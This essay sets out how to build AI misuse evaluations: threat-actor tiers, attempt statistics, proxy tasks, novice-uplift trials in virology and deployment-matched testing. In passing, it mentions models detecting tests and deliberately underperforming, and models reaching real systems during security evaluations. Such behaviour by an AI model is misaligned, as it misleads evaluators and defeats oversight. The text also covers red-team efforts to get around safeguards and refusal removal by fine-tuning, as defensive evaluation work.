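The US research organisation RAND took a simpler approach in *Securing AI Model Weights*, its 2024 report on preventing the theft of trained models. It ranked attackers on a single scale with five tiers of "operational capacity". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same tiers to the theft of research know-how.

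| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but already have access |
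| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

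Each of RAND's tiers includes the capacities of all the tiers below it. This is convenient for planning security, because a defence that stops ten professionals should also stop one amateur. RAND acknowledges that the scale simplifies real attackers. For example, the third tier groups insiders with crime syndicates, because a robust defence against either needs a similar investment. But insiders have much less money and expertise than a syndicate, and they are already inside the organisation. For a capability evaluation, it would be better to separate the two groups, because they would want different help from a model.

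Zhang's graduate researcher, with a first-tier budget but a third-tier amount of time, doesn't fit the scale well either. But Zhang's financial tiers are also too broad at the top, where "over $10 million" covers both $11 million and $1 billion. An evaluator concerned about state programmes should give a specific budget figure.

The person who steals a model may also differ from the person who misuses it. In the policy that Zhang surveyed, Google DeepMind argues that the actors who would gain the most help with CBRN weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of RAND's third tier. A developer with this view needs one profile for deciding how well to protect the weights and another for testing what the model can do for its users.

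### From the profile to the test

A completed profile limits an evaluator's reasonable choices. The table applies this to the graduate researcher. The advice on testers comes from Zhang, and the other settings are inferences from the tiers.

| Attribute and tier | Setting for the test |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication, S2 | Testers can run a downloaded model and change its settings, but not retrain it |
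| Prior domain knowledge, P3 | Testers are doctoral or postdoctoral researchers in microbiology |
| Organisational capacity, C1 | Each tester works alone |
| Operational infrastructure, I2 | Plans may assume the equipment of an ordinary university laboratory, which the evaluator lists |
| Financial capacity, F1 | Model use and purchases together cost less than $1,000 |
| Time horizon, T4 | Testers work in repeated sessions over several weeks, with time to practise first |

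An actor's technical skill determines how much elicitation is realistic. Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. For a basic actor, Zhang suggests testing prompts that try to get around the model's refusals. An expert actor could also fine-tune the model, search systematically for better prompts and connect it to other software. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and reports the result as a risk from basic users overstates what those users could do. Testing only simple prompts would understate the risk from experts.

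The actor's knowledge affects the task as well as the choice of testers. When a model works through a long task alone, it may fail early on a step the actor could have done without help, and the evaluator then learns nothing about the later steps. Zhang suggests giving the model the parts the actor would already know, as hints or completed subtasks. For the graduate researcher, that could mean providing the basic microbiology and asking the model to organise the work. For organised groups, Zhang suggests several sessions in which testers take different roles, because one person in one session can't reproduce a division of labour.

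An attacker's budget matters even when the model does all the work. Zhang cites research by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at cyber tasks more often when they had larger token budgets, so earlier evaluations with small budgets had underestimated what an attacker could achieve. A cap of a few dollars per task may be realistic for someone with $500, but it is a poor test of what a group with $500,000 could do.

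Evaluators also need to consider how much time an attacker has. Testers in an unfamiliar environment may spend their first hours learning how it works, while a real attacker with months would soon get past that stage. Zhang warns that a short test can understate how useful a model is because it ends before the testers are working at full speed.

### How many attempts to allow

Money and time together limit how often an actor can try. Evaluators often report results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better reflects a particular actor's time and money, and the choice can completely change the result. If each attempt has probability p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

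1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a 2% chance per attempt, p is 0.02, and the formula gives these results:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, an evaluator who makes only five will see only failures about 90% of the time, even though an actor who makes 200 will almost certainly succeed at least once. Five straight failures are weak evidence, because even a model that succeeded 45% of the time would produce them in about one test out of 20. To rule out a 2% success rate with 95% confidence, the evaluator would need 149 failures in a row.

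The profile helps the evaluator choose k. Suppose each attempt costs $20 and takes two hours. The graduate researcher's budget covers at most 50 attempts, which gives a 64% chance of success. Another of Zhang's profiles is a criminal group with at least $50,000 and up to a week. The group could pay for 2,500 attempts, but one copy of the model would complete only 84 in a week, which gives an 82% chance of success. Three copies in parallel would complete 252, raising the chance above 99%.

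Many actors can also make one attempt each. RAND estimates how feasible each kind of attack is for a single operation, and warns that at least one success is more likely across many operations. It also estimates that the most cyber-capable states can each run more than 100 fourth-tier operations a year. If each of 100 operations had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 87%.

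These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is often wrong. Suppose a model always solves one task out of 50 and never solves the other 49. Its average success rate is 2%, but an actor who needs one of the other 49 will fail however many times they try. Evaluators can check for this by repeating each task and reporting its success rate separately.

Attempts also affect one another. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance next time, so the formula underestimates the chance of success. It can overestimate that chance when defenders respond to failed attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, and each failure has a 10% chance of triggering a response that permanently ends the attack, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10), or about 17%, even with unlimited money and time.

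Finally, the actor has to recognise a success. Someone attacking a computer usually finds out quickly whether the code worked. A novice with 200 answers to a laboratory problem may not know which one is right, and testing each could take weeks and use up scarce materials. In that case, pass@200, which measures how often at least one of the 200 answers is correct, may greatly overstate how often the novice could find and use a correct answer.

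### When the testers cannot match the actor

Even a well-designed test rarely reproduces the actor completely. NIST acknowledges that organisations may be unable to match a malicious actor's time, resources, infrastructure or specialist expertise, and that a realistic simulation may be too dangerous or unethical. It advises evaluators to compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with the relevant actor's, and to close the gaps as far as they can. Where gaps remain, evaluators can make the red team's task easier, for example by giving it more access to the model or by splitting a complex task into parts. The red team should also have at least as much information about the system as an attacker would.

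Suppose the actor has six months but the testers have only two weeks. The evaluator could complete the early stages for the testers so that they spend the full two weeks on the hardest step. If they still fail, the evaluator has fairly good evidence about what can be done on that step in two weeks, but must still consider what the actor might achieve with more time. NIST asks evaluators to account for any such gap when they interpret the results. OpenAI similarly treats the result of a single round of elicitation in a capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

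NIST also suggests a margin of safety, a buffer between the risk a developer measures before release and the risk it expects in the real world. The margin can allow for the extra time, resources and knowledge that malicious actors may have, and for new ways around the safeguards they may discover after release. It should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain. NIST gives no formula for its size, so a developer that uses a margin needs to explain how it chose the size.

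Testers can also be more skilled than the users a threat model describes. Developers often use experts to test for risks from novices, but experts ask better questions and notice more of the model's mistakes. Novices would probably fail where the experts fail, but when the experts succeed, the evaluator still needs an uplift trial with novices.

### How much precision the evidence supports

Tiers can look much more certain than the evidence behind them. Zhang bases the financial tiers mainly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. There is much less evidence about expensive operations, and the main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that spent about $69 million in 2026 dollars on producing the nerve agent sarin. Zhang therefore calls the top tier preliminary.

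The time tiers have similar problems. For physical attacks, Zhang uses a database of US terrorism cases, but only 272 of its 1,360 cases had usable information on timing. For cyberattacks, the data measure how long intruders stayed in a network before they were detected, a median of 14 days in 2025, which leaves out preparation before the break-in. Zhang treats both datasets as rough proxies, since neither was designed to measure misuse of AI. He also adds shorter tiers because AI may speed up attacks.

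Zhang also reports the US figures inconsistently. The text gives the middle half of planning times as 20 to 95 days, but the first and third quartiles listed beside that range are 20 and 285 days. An evaluator who relied on the shorter range could easily give testers too little time.

More data would not entirely solve the problem, because researchers mostly learn about attackers who are caught or identified. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The experts also agreed much less about the capabilities of attackers in the top two tiers than about the capabilities of those in the lower three. Precise figures are therefore hardest to justify for the most capable actors.

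The best reply to this objection is that every evaluation already makes assumptions about the actor. If testers have one week and $200, the evaluator is assuming that the actor has no more than that, or that more would make little difference. Leaving the assumption out of the report doesn't make it better founded, only harder to challenge. Zhang argues that a common set of attributes would also expose disagreements between developers who appear to be measuring the same risk. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but a tier is still not a measurement. A developer could also choose a profile that its model was likely to pass, and the 12,500 combinations would usually include one.

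Evaluators can reduce both problems by giving a range where they are unsure, as Zhang's scheme allows, and by stating the source of each value. They can also repeat the test with the next tier's budget or number of attempts. If the chance of success rises from 10% to 98%, the conclusion depends on a guess about the actor, and the decision maker needs to know that. Zhang also proposes outside audits and a public registry that would record profiles before the results are known, to prevent developers from choosing a convenient profile afterwards. Economists and medical researchers already register trial plans in a similar way.

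The amount of detail in a profile should also depend on the model. For chemical and biological misuse, NIST considers detailed profiles necessary mainly when a model may extend what malicious actors can already do. For other models, a comparison with existing models is usually enough. NIST gives three broad examples of non-state actors: an organised violent group with some funding and possible access to facilities, an individual with advanced scientific expertise, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money. Government agencies have sensitive information about real threats that developers lack, and NIST suggests that these agencies supply developers with suitable profiles.

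## Choosing test tasks that stand for the harm

Testers cannot ethically start an outbreak or black out a city, so evaluators use proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable stand-ins for parts of the harmful act. A proxy task is informative when succeeding at it requires overcoming the same obstacle that holds the attacker back. To find such obstacles, an evaluator first has to list the steps from the attacker's decision to the damage.

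### Breaking a harm into steps

It is usually easiest to identify the steps by working backwards from the target harm. The evaluator asks what must have happened just before it, and repeats the question until the chain reaches something the actor already has. A step is small enough when it has one main obstacle and an end point that an observer could recognise. "Make the weapon" is too large a step, because one person might fail at it for lack of knowledge and another for lack of practice, and a model would help them to different degrees.

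If the harm requires every step, the actor's chance of causing it is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of completing a step after completing all the earlier ones. Suppose a novice who wants to cause an outbreak has a 90% chance of making a workable plan, a 30% chance of getting materials and a workspace, a 20% chance of producing the agent and a 50% chance of releasing it effectively. These invented figures give a total of 2.7%. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise the total only to 3%, while one that raised the chance of production to 60% would triple it to 8.1%. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore test the steps that are hard for this actor and that a model could plausibly make easier.

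The formula describes a single route, but a model might suggest another that avoids the hardest step. The evaluator should therefore ask experts whether such a route exists before treating any step as unavoidable. The table gives possible proxies for the novice's route.

| Step | Main obstacle | Possible proxy task | What the proxy leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the work | Knowing what to do and in what order | Write a plan for a harmless project of similar difficulty, for experts to grade | Whether the planner could carry it out |
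| Get materials and a workspace | Cost, suppliers' checks and other people's suspicions | A planning exercise with fictional suppliers | How real suppliers and neighbours would react |
| Produce the agent | Laboratory skill and finding out why experiments fail | Troubleshooting questions, or laboratory work with a harmless virus | Questions omit the handwork; a supplied laboratory omits the previous step |
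| Release it | Specialist knowledge and testing | Confidential expert review of the model's answers | Practical failures, and the response of health authorities |

The 2024 paper *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* examines how well the evidence supports fears of AI-enabled biological attacks. It calls for more accurate threat models of how AI adds to the risk of physical harm, and for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions.

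The same method works for unintended harm. A patient may take a wrong dose because they leave out an important fact, the chatbot gives advice that would suit someone else, they believe it, and no pharmacist catches the mistake. Medical exam questions are a poor proxy for this chain of events because they normally include every relevant fact. A simulated patient who mentions a kidney problem only when asked would test the first step.

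### Construct validity and external validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure, and external validity if its results hold outside the test conditions. For example, a written driving test can accurately measure whether people know the rules of the road but predict very little about how they brake on ice.

The 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses both terms. Under this guidance, evaluators should decide why they are testing, define exactly what they want to measure and what the test leaves out, and then check that the test measures what they defined. If an ability has several components, they should measure each one separately or make sure that one does not distort the measurement of another.

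When choosing an existing benchmark, evaluators should record whether it measures the ability directly, predicts a real outcome, or is only conceptually related to what they want to know. If it is only conceptually related, the Network advises using threat models, use cases and expert knowledge to justify the connection. Most proxies for catastrophic misuse are of this kind, so their scores are only as useful as the argument connecting the test to a step in the chain.

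Automatic grading can weaken that connection. The Network warns that it draws evaluators towards what a machine can easily score and away from what they want to measure. It recommends checking automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample. Its guidance covers choosing and running existing automated tests, and leaves the design of new tests and uplift trials to other documents. An evaluator worried about a physical step in the chain will also need those documents.

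Several items in the guidance match, almost word for word, a checklist that Bean, Kearns and colleagues published in *Measuring what Matters* (2025). The checklist came from a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences held between 2018 and 2024. They kept the 2,189 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models, used a language model to narrow these to 522, and selected the final 445 by hand. For each benchmark, 29 expert reviewers recorded what its creators claimed to measure, which tasks and scoring they used, and what they concluded.

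Of the papers, 78.2% defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from readily available data. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and without these a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead reflects ability or luck.

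These percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer checked 46 of the papers, the average agreement score was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The sample also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which include many of the tests in developers' model reports. The review is good evidence that weak validity is common in academic benchmarks, but each misuse benchmark still needs its own check.

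Bean and colleagues recommend looking for skills other than the one being tested that affect the score. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that its creators presented as useful for studying informal reasoning. Solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models scored significantly lower on newly written problems of the same type, probably because some of the models had been trained on the originals. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want more evidence before anyone treats it as a test of logical reasoning.

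Biosecurity benchmarks can have a similar gap between task and claim. ProtocolQA, one of the biology tests in LAB-Bench, tests whether a model can find artificial errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. The test may measure error-finding quite well, but it doesn't correspond to an obstacle that attacker would face.

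### What a virology question test covers

Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio created it to measure how well AI systems can diagnose problems in complex virology experiments. Many questions combine text with images, and the answers are meant to depend on practical knowledge that people can't find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of them.

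The low expert score partly reflects strict marking. In the format that researchers used for later comparisons, each question has between four and ten statements, and a correct answer must identify every true one. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, will get a six-statement question right only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). A large difference in scores can therefore come from a smaller difference in knowledge. On six-statement questions, a rise in score from 5% to 28% would correspond to a rise in accuracy on each statement from about 61% to 81%.

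The test covers only one obstacle in the production step, diagnosing a failed experiment that someone has already described well. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the questions also exclude explicitly hazardous material. The Beam team tested the model on only the text questions, on which experts scored 21.1%, and cautioned against treating the model's results as scores on the full test.

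The test does not cover getting materials and a laboratory. Virology experts whom Ho and Berg quote describe the facilities for making synthetic viruses as "expensive to assemble and operate, and difficult to acquire without being noticed". Troubleshooting questions also don't measure whether an actor could avoid being noticed. Ho and Berg add that quite a few people already have access to such facilities, so these obstacles matter much less for some actors than for others.

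A question test also omits hands-on skill, such as keeping cells free of contamination or recognising by eye that they are unhealthy. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of this skill, but accept that settling the matter would require physical tests. Novices also have difficulty knowing what to ask. The test supplies a clear question in technical language, while a novice may see only a cloudy dish and not know which details to report.

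This kind of test can't measure intent, because the same correct answer would help a vaccine researcher and a terrorist. Evidence about how many people want to cause an outbreak has to come from other sources, such as intelligence work or research on past attacks.

Newer benchmarks test some of what earlier ones leave out. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that benchmarks built from the charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work, where experiments fail and observations conflict. The new tasks are closer to what an experimenter sees, although the model still does none of the physical work.

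### Two trials with novices

Two trials published in February 2026 tested whether AI helps novices with work relevant to making a virus. One, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave novices computer-based tasks and compared those who had large language models (LLMs, the type of AI behind chatbots) with those who had only the internet. This Zhang is not the one who proposed the six attributes of threat actors. The team came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

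The other trial, run by the research organisation Active Site, took place in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants received safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

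| | Computer trial | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices: 10 without a science or engineering background, 47 with one and with programming experience | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates |
| Comparison | The group of 10 alternated between having models and not; each of the 47 had one condition | Random assignment: 77 people with models and the internet, 76 with the internet only |
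| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours over eight weeks |
| Tasks | Eight sets of written, coding and design problems | Measuring liquids, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring genetic material |
| Main result | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with models | 5.2% completed the three core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Uncertainty | Odds ratio 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 | Risk ratio 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 |

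Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but the confidence interval is for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.053, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy rose to about three and a half times its starting level, which is still a large effect.

Novices with models averaged 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Without models, novices averaged 5.1% and experts 22.2%. On a set of molecular biology questions, novices with models scored 25.3%, still below the experts' 32.5%. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which means many participants were not getting the best available help.

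The exception was Long-Form Virology, an expert-level design challenge. Novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models made little difference because everyone had received the key scientific paper and didn't need to find it. The result is too weak to settle where models help, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

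Other features of the computer trial limit how far its results apply. Ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, so differences among individuals could greatly affect the results. Some participants had already worked on evaluating or prompting language models, so they were more skilled with AI than many novices. A few found questions from two of the public benchmarks online, and everyone knew whether they had access to a model.

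The laboratory trial has a stronger design but too few successes. Four people with models and five without completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against the very large effect they had planned for, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

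Some results suggested a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered main comparison.

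For a threat model in which a novice tries to produce a dangerous virus, the computer trial supports the claim that mid-2025 models could greatly improve the novice's written answers. The laboratory trial supports the narrower claim that such improvements did not lead to a large increase in completed laboratory work within eight weeks. Neither trial tested whether a novice could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or release anything. Hong and colleagues also simplified some tasks and tested them separately, so even the nine people who completed the core sequence did not show they could run a whole project.

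The effects differ even on a common scale, with an odds ratio of about 1.8 for the cell-growing results and 4.16 for the computer trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that considers both trials, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. But AI doesn't always help much with computer work. The review also covers two earlier studies, by OpenAI and RAND, that found no significant improvement in people's written answers or attack plans. Differences in the models and tasks could explain these results and also make it hard to attribute the whole gap between the 2026 trials to hands-on skill.

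A later look at the laboratory trial's records gives a more specific reason for caution. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND compared participants' chats with their laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA-assembly task, in which participants first chose which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, a step they could do entirely at a computer.

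Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many people had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of them completed the task. That is a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% when all 56 are counted as having started correctly. People who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so the others might not have reached 41% even with better advice.

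Models had often given wrong advice, which helps explain the low success rate. Hong and colleagues also noticed this problem, but the new count shows how much a chain of steps can change when an evaluator separates the thinking from the hands-on work. An evaluator who records only whether people assembled the DNA cannot tell whether the thinking or the hands-on work held them back.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written requests better, so the trial is a poor basis for reassurance about current models. A new trial would be the best way to measure how much the better advice helps, since people might still ignore it or fail at a later step.

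### What a failure or a success proves

When a test task is an easier version of a step in an attack, a model's failure is stronger evidence of safety than its success is of danger. A model that fails the easier version is unlikely to help an attacker who needs help with the real step, but a model that passes may still fail at the real step, and the attacker may fail at other steps.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could give a novice decisive help with production. A model with that ability would pass an easy question test 98% of the time, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of evidence, gives the probability of danger after a failure as

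(0.20 × 0.02) ÷ (0.20 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 1%

After a pass, the probability rises only to 29%, because so many harmless models pass too. The table compares this with two other tests.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Probability of danger after a failure | Probability of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with good elicitation | 98% | 60% | 1% | 29% |
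| Easy, with poor elicitation | 80% | 60% | 11% | 25% |
| Hard | 70% | 5% | 7% | 78% |

The middle row shows why a low score is reassuring only if the evaluator tried seriously to get a high one. Refusals, poor prompts, missing tools or too few attempts can all make a capable model fail. A model may also detect the test and deliberately underperform. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* stresses that the quality of elicitation limits how well a test can rule out an ability. It adds that wrongly ruling out a biological risk is much worse than wrongly raising an alarm.

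The step must also be necessary for the actor in the threat model. A model that fails basic biology questions may still help an expert organise a project, because the expert doesn't need help with the biology. A model that can't find a software flaw may still be able to use one that the attacker has bought. In both cases the low score is correct but irrelevant to how the harm would occur.

For harm to ordinary users, a low test score can be a sign of danger rather than safety. A health chatbot needs medical knowledge to be safe, so failing an easy medical exam is strong evidence that patients shouldn't rely on it. Passing is much weaker evidence of safety, since the chatbot may still fail to ask about a patient's other medicines. The evaluator has to determine whether the tested ability makes the harm possible or helps prevent it.

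Easy tests are now much less useful for ruling out misuse, because leading models pass them. One of the laboratory trial's researchers, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), observes that by 2025 many benchmarks could no longer clearly rule out risk. The blog post *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* opens with a similar difficulty, in which a hypothetical chief executive has to judge a model with excellent biology scores while sceptics object that the questions test only what anyone could have looked up.

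The table's last row shows the trade-off in using a harder test. Passing raises the probability of danger to 78%, but failing is less reassuring than failing an easy test, since some dangerous models would fail too. Evaluators can get both kinds of evidence by using tasks at several levels of difficulty. RAND's *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in existing biology benchmarks no longer provided useful information. Some difficult tasks still distinguished between models, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks.

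Even a large effect in a realistic trial would not translate directly into an equal increase in harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that models made novices five times as successful, forecasters would associate that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it shows that they did not expect success in the laboratory to carry over in full to the rest of the chain.

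Trials are too slow to run for every model. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR's author proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run in between. To link the two, SecureBio suggests identifying the points where a model's advice helped or misled trial participants, then looking for benchmark questions that test the same points. If a newer model does better on those questions, the evaluator has a specific reason to expect better results in the laboratory.

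Such questions would take far fewer resources than a trial, but researchers would need several trials to learn how well the questions predict success. METR's proposal also covers only releases that a developer can largely reverse, so a company that plans to publish a model's weights needs the trial results before release.

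## Matching the test to the deployment, its access and its safeguards

Even a well-chosen task can give misleading results if the evaluator tests a different product from the one people will use. The same model may refuse a request on a public website but answer it for a vetted security firm or for anyone who has downloaded and altered the weights. An evaluation should therefore describe the deployment in as much detail as it describes the threat actor.

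### Deployment facts to state

| Fact | What to state | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and the dates of the test | A later version may be more capable, or refuse more |
| Access | Public website, programming interface, programme for vetted customers, or downloadable weights | Access determines who can use the model, which safeguards apply and whether users can retrain it |
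| Tools and internet | Every tool the model can use, and whether it can go online | A search tool can supply facts the model lacks, and a model that can run code can check its own work |
| Connected software | The application around the model, and the data and accounts it can reach | A model alone can draft a payment order, but one with access to a bank account can also send it |
| Safeguards | Which ones are on, at what settings and for which accounts | Refusals lower the score without lowering the underlying ability |
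| Monitoring | What the developer records, who reviews it and how quickly they act | An actor who succeeds in a one-day test might lose their account during a month-long project |
| Defences of the target | Security products, staff on watch, and other checks | An attack that works on an unwatched network may fail once somebody responds |

The risk scenario should determine these settings, including the connected software and the assumed type of user. For the insider at the power company, a realistic test would use an ordinary developer's account and coding tools that can run programs on a work computer. Testing in a chat window without tools would probably understate the help the model could give the insider. Giving the model administrator rights would skip the step the insider finds hardest.

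"Safeguards on" can describe several conditions. OpenAI makes its Astra model refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that it considers higher risk, so a red team using a new account in good standing may get different results from one using a flagged account. The evaluator should say which kind of account the threat actor would have. Account checks also do little against people who buy access from someone else. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed more AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC links the lower cost of these attacks to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

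Internet access affects the safety of a test as well as its result. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Removing internet access greatly reduces that danger, but the evaluator may then underestimate a model that would normally look things up. Giving the model an offline copy of public manuals can partly correct for this.

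Where several kinds of access are possible, NIST suggests finding the lowest level of access at which a red team can reach its goal. Knowing that level is often more useful than a single score. If the team succeeds only with the weights, keeping the model hosted is an important protection. If it succeeds with an ordinary account, the developer needs better safeguards or a more restricted release.

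### What the model can do and what a user can get

Testing a model without safeguards estimates what it could do, while testing the full product estimates what a user could get from it. Suppose a model completes 80% of a set of tasks with its safeguards off, but a red team can get the finished product to complete only 4%. The difference estimates how much the safeguards block for people with that team's skill and time. If the safeguards fail, the 80% figure is the relevant estimate.

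If an evaluator tests only the full product, a score of 4% could come from a weak model or from a strong model behind effective filters. The two need different precautions, because only the strong model becomes dangerous if somebody steals the weights or the developer relaxes the filters. If the model scores 4% without any safeguards, even after the evaluator has made a serious attempt to raise that score, the developer may not need a safeguard test for that harm. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests leading AI models, recognises this in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as an alternative way to argue that a deployment is safe.

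The decision at hand determines which test an evaluator needs.

| Decision | Test needed |
|---|---|
| Whether a model needs safeguards for a particular harm | The model without safeguards, after thorough elicitation |
| Whether the public product is ready for release | The full product, with the accounts and tools that the public will have |
| Whether to give vetted customers a version that refuses less | That version, along with the vetting and monitoring around it |
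| How well to protect the weights from theft | The model without safeguards, including after fine-tuning |
| Whether to publish the weights | The model without safeguards, after the fine-tuning and with the tools that a capable actor could add |
| Whether to launch an application built on another company's model | The finished application |

Many decisions need both kinds of test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the Institute tested the capabilities and cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately. In the capability evaluation, the model completed a 32-step simulated intrusion into a company network in two of ten attempts. The Institute cautioned that such results do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get from the model.

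Percentages from safeguard tests depend on the requests in the test. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but neither figure measures how long a determined person would need to get something useful, or whether monitoring would catch that person first.

NIST advises that a proxy task should be at least as easy to achieve as the real harm, counting any difficulty that the safeguards add. A harmless proxy may not trigger a filter at all, so success on it would not show how the filter handles dangerous requests. Evaluators can confirm that the safeguards react to the proxy roughly as they would to a dangerous request.

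Evaluations of harm to ordinary users should usually test the full product. A hospital's patient chatbot combines a model with the hospital's instructions, medical records and rules for calling a nurse, and any of these could cause or prevent a wrong dose. NIST notes that companies building on a model can inherit its misuse risks and change them through their own design choices. They can inherit and change its mistakes in the same way. Safeguards can also cause harm if they make the chatbot refuse an urgent question, so the hospital should count unhelpful refusals as failures.

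### Downloadable weights and the gpt-oss tests

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on tests of the product as released, because users can change the model. As Zhang notes, the developer also can't monitor or moderate use. The evaluator should therefore not count account checks or monitoring as safeguards, and should assume that some users will remove the model's refusals.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI had to consider that users could download and modify them. A test of the original model would have measured its behavior only for users who left it unmodified. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity by fine-tuning it. A skilled malicious user might do roughly the same, though OpenAI had far more expertise and computing power than most such users.

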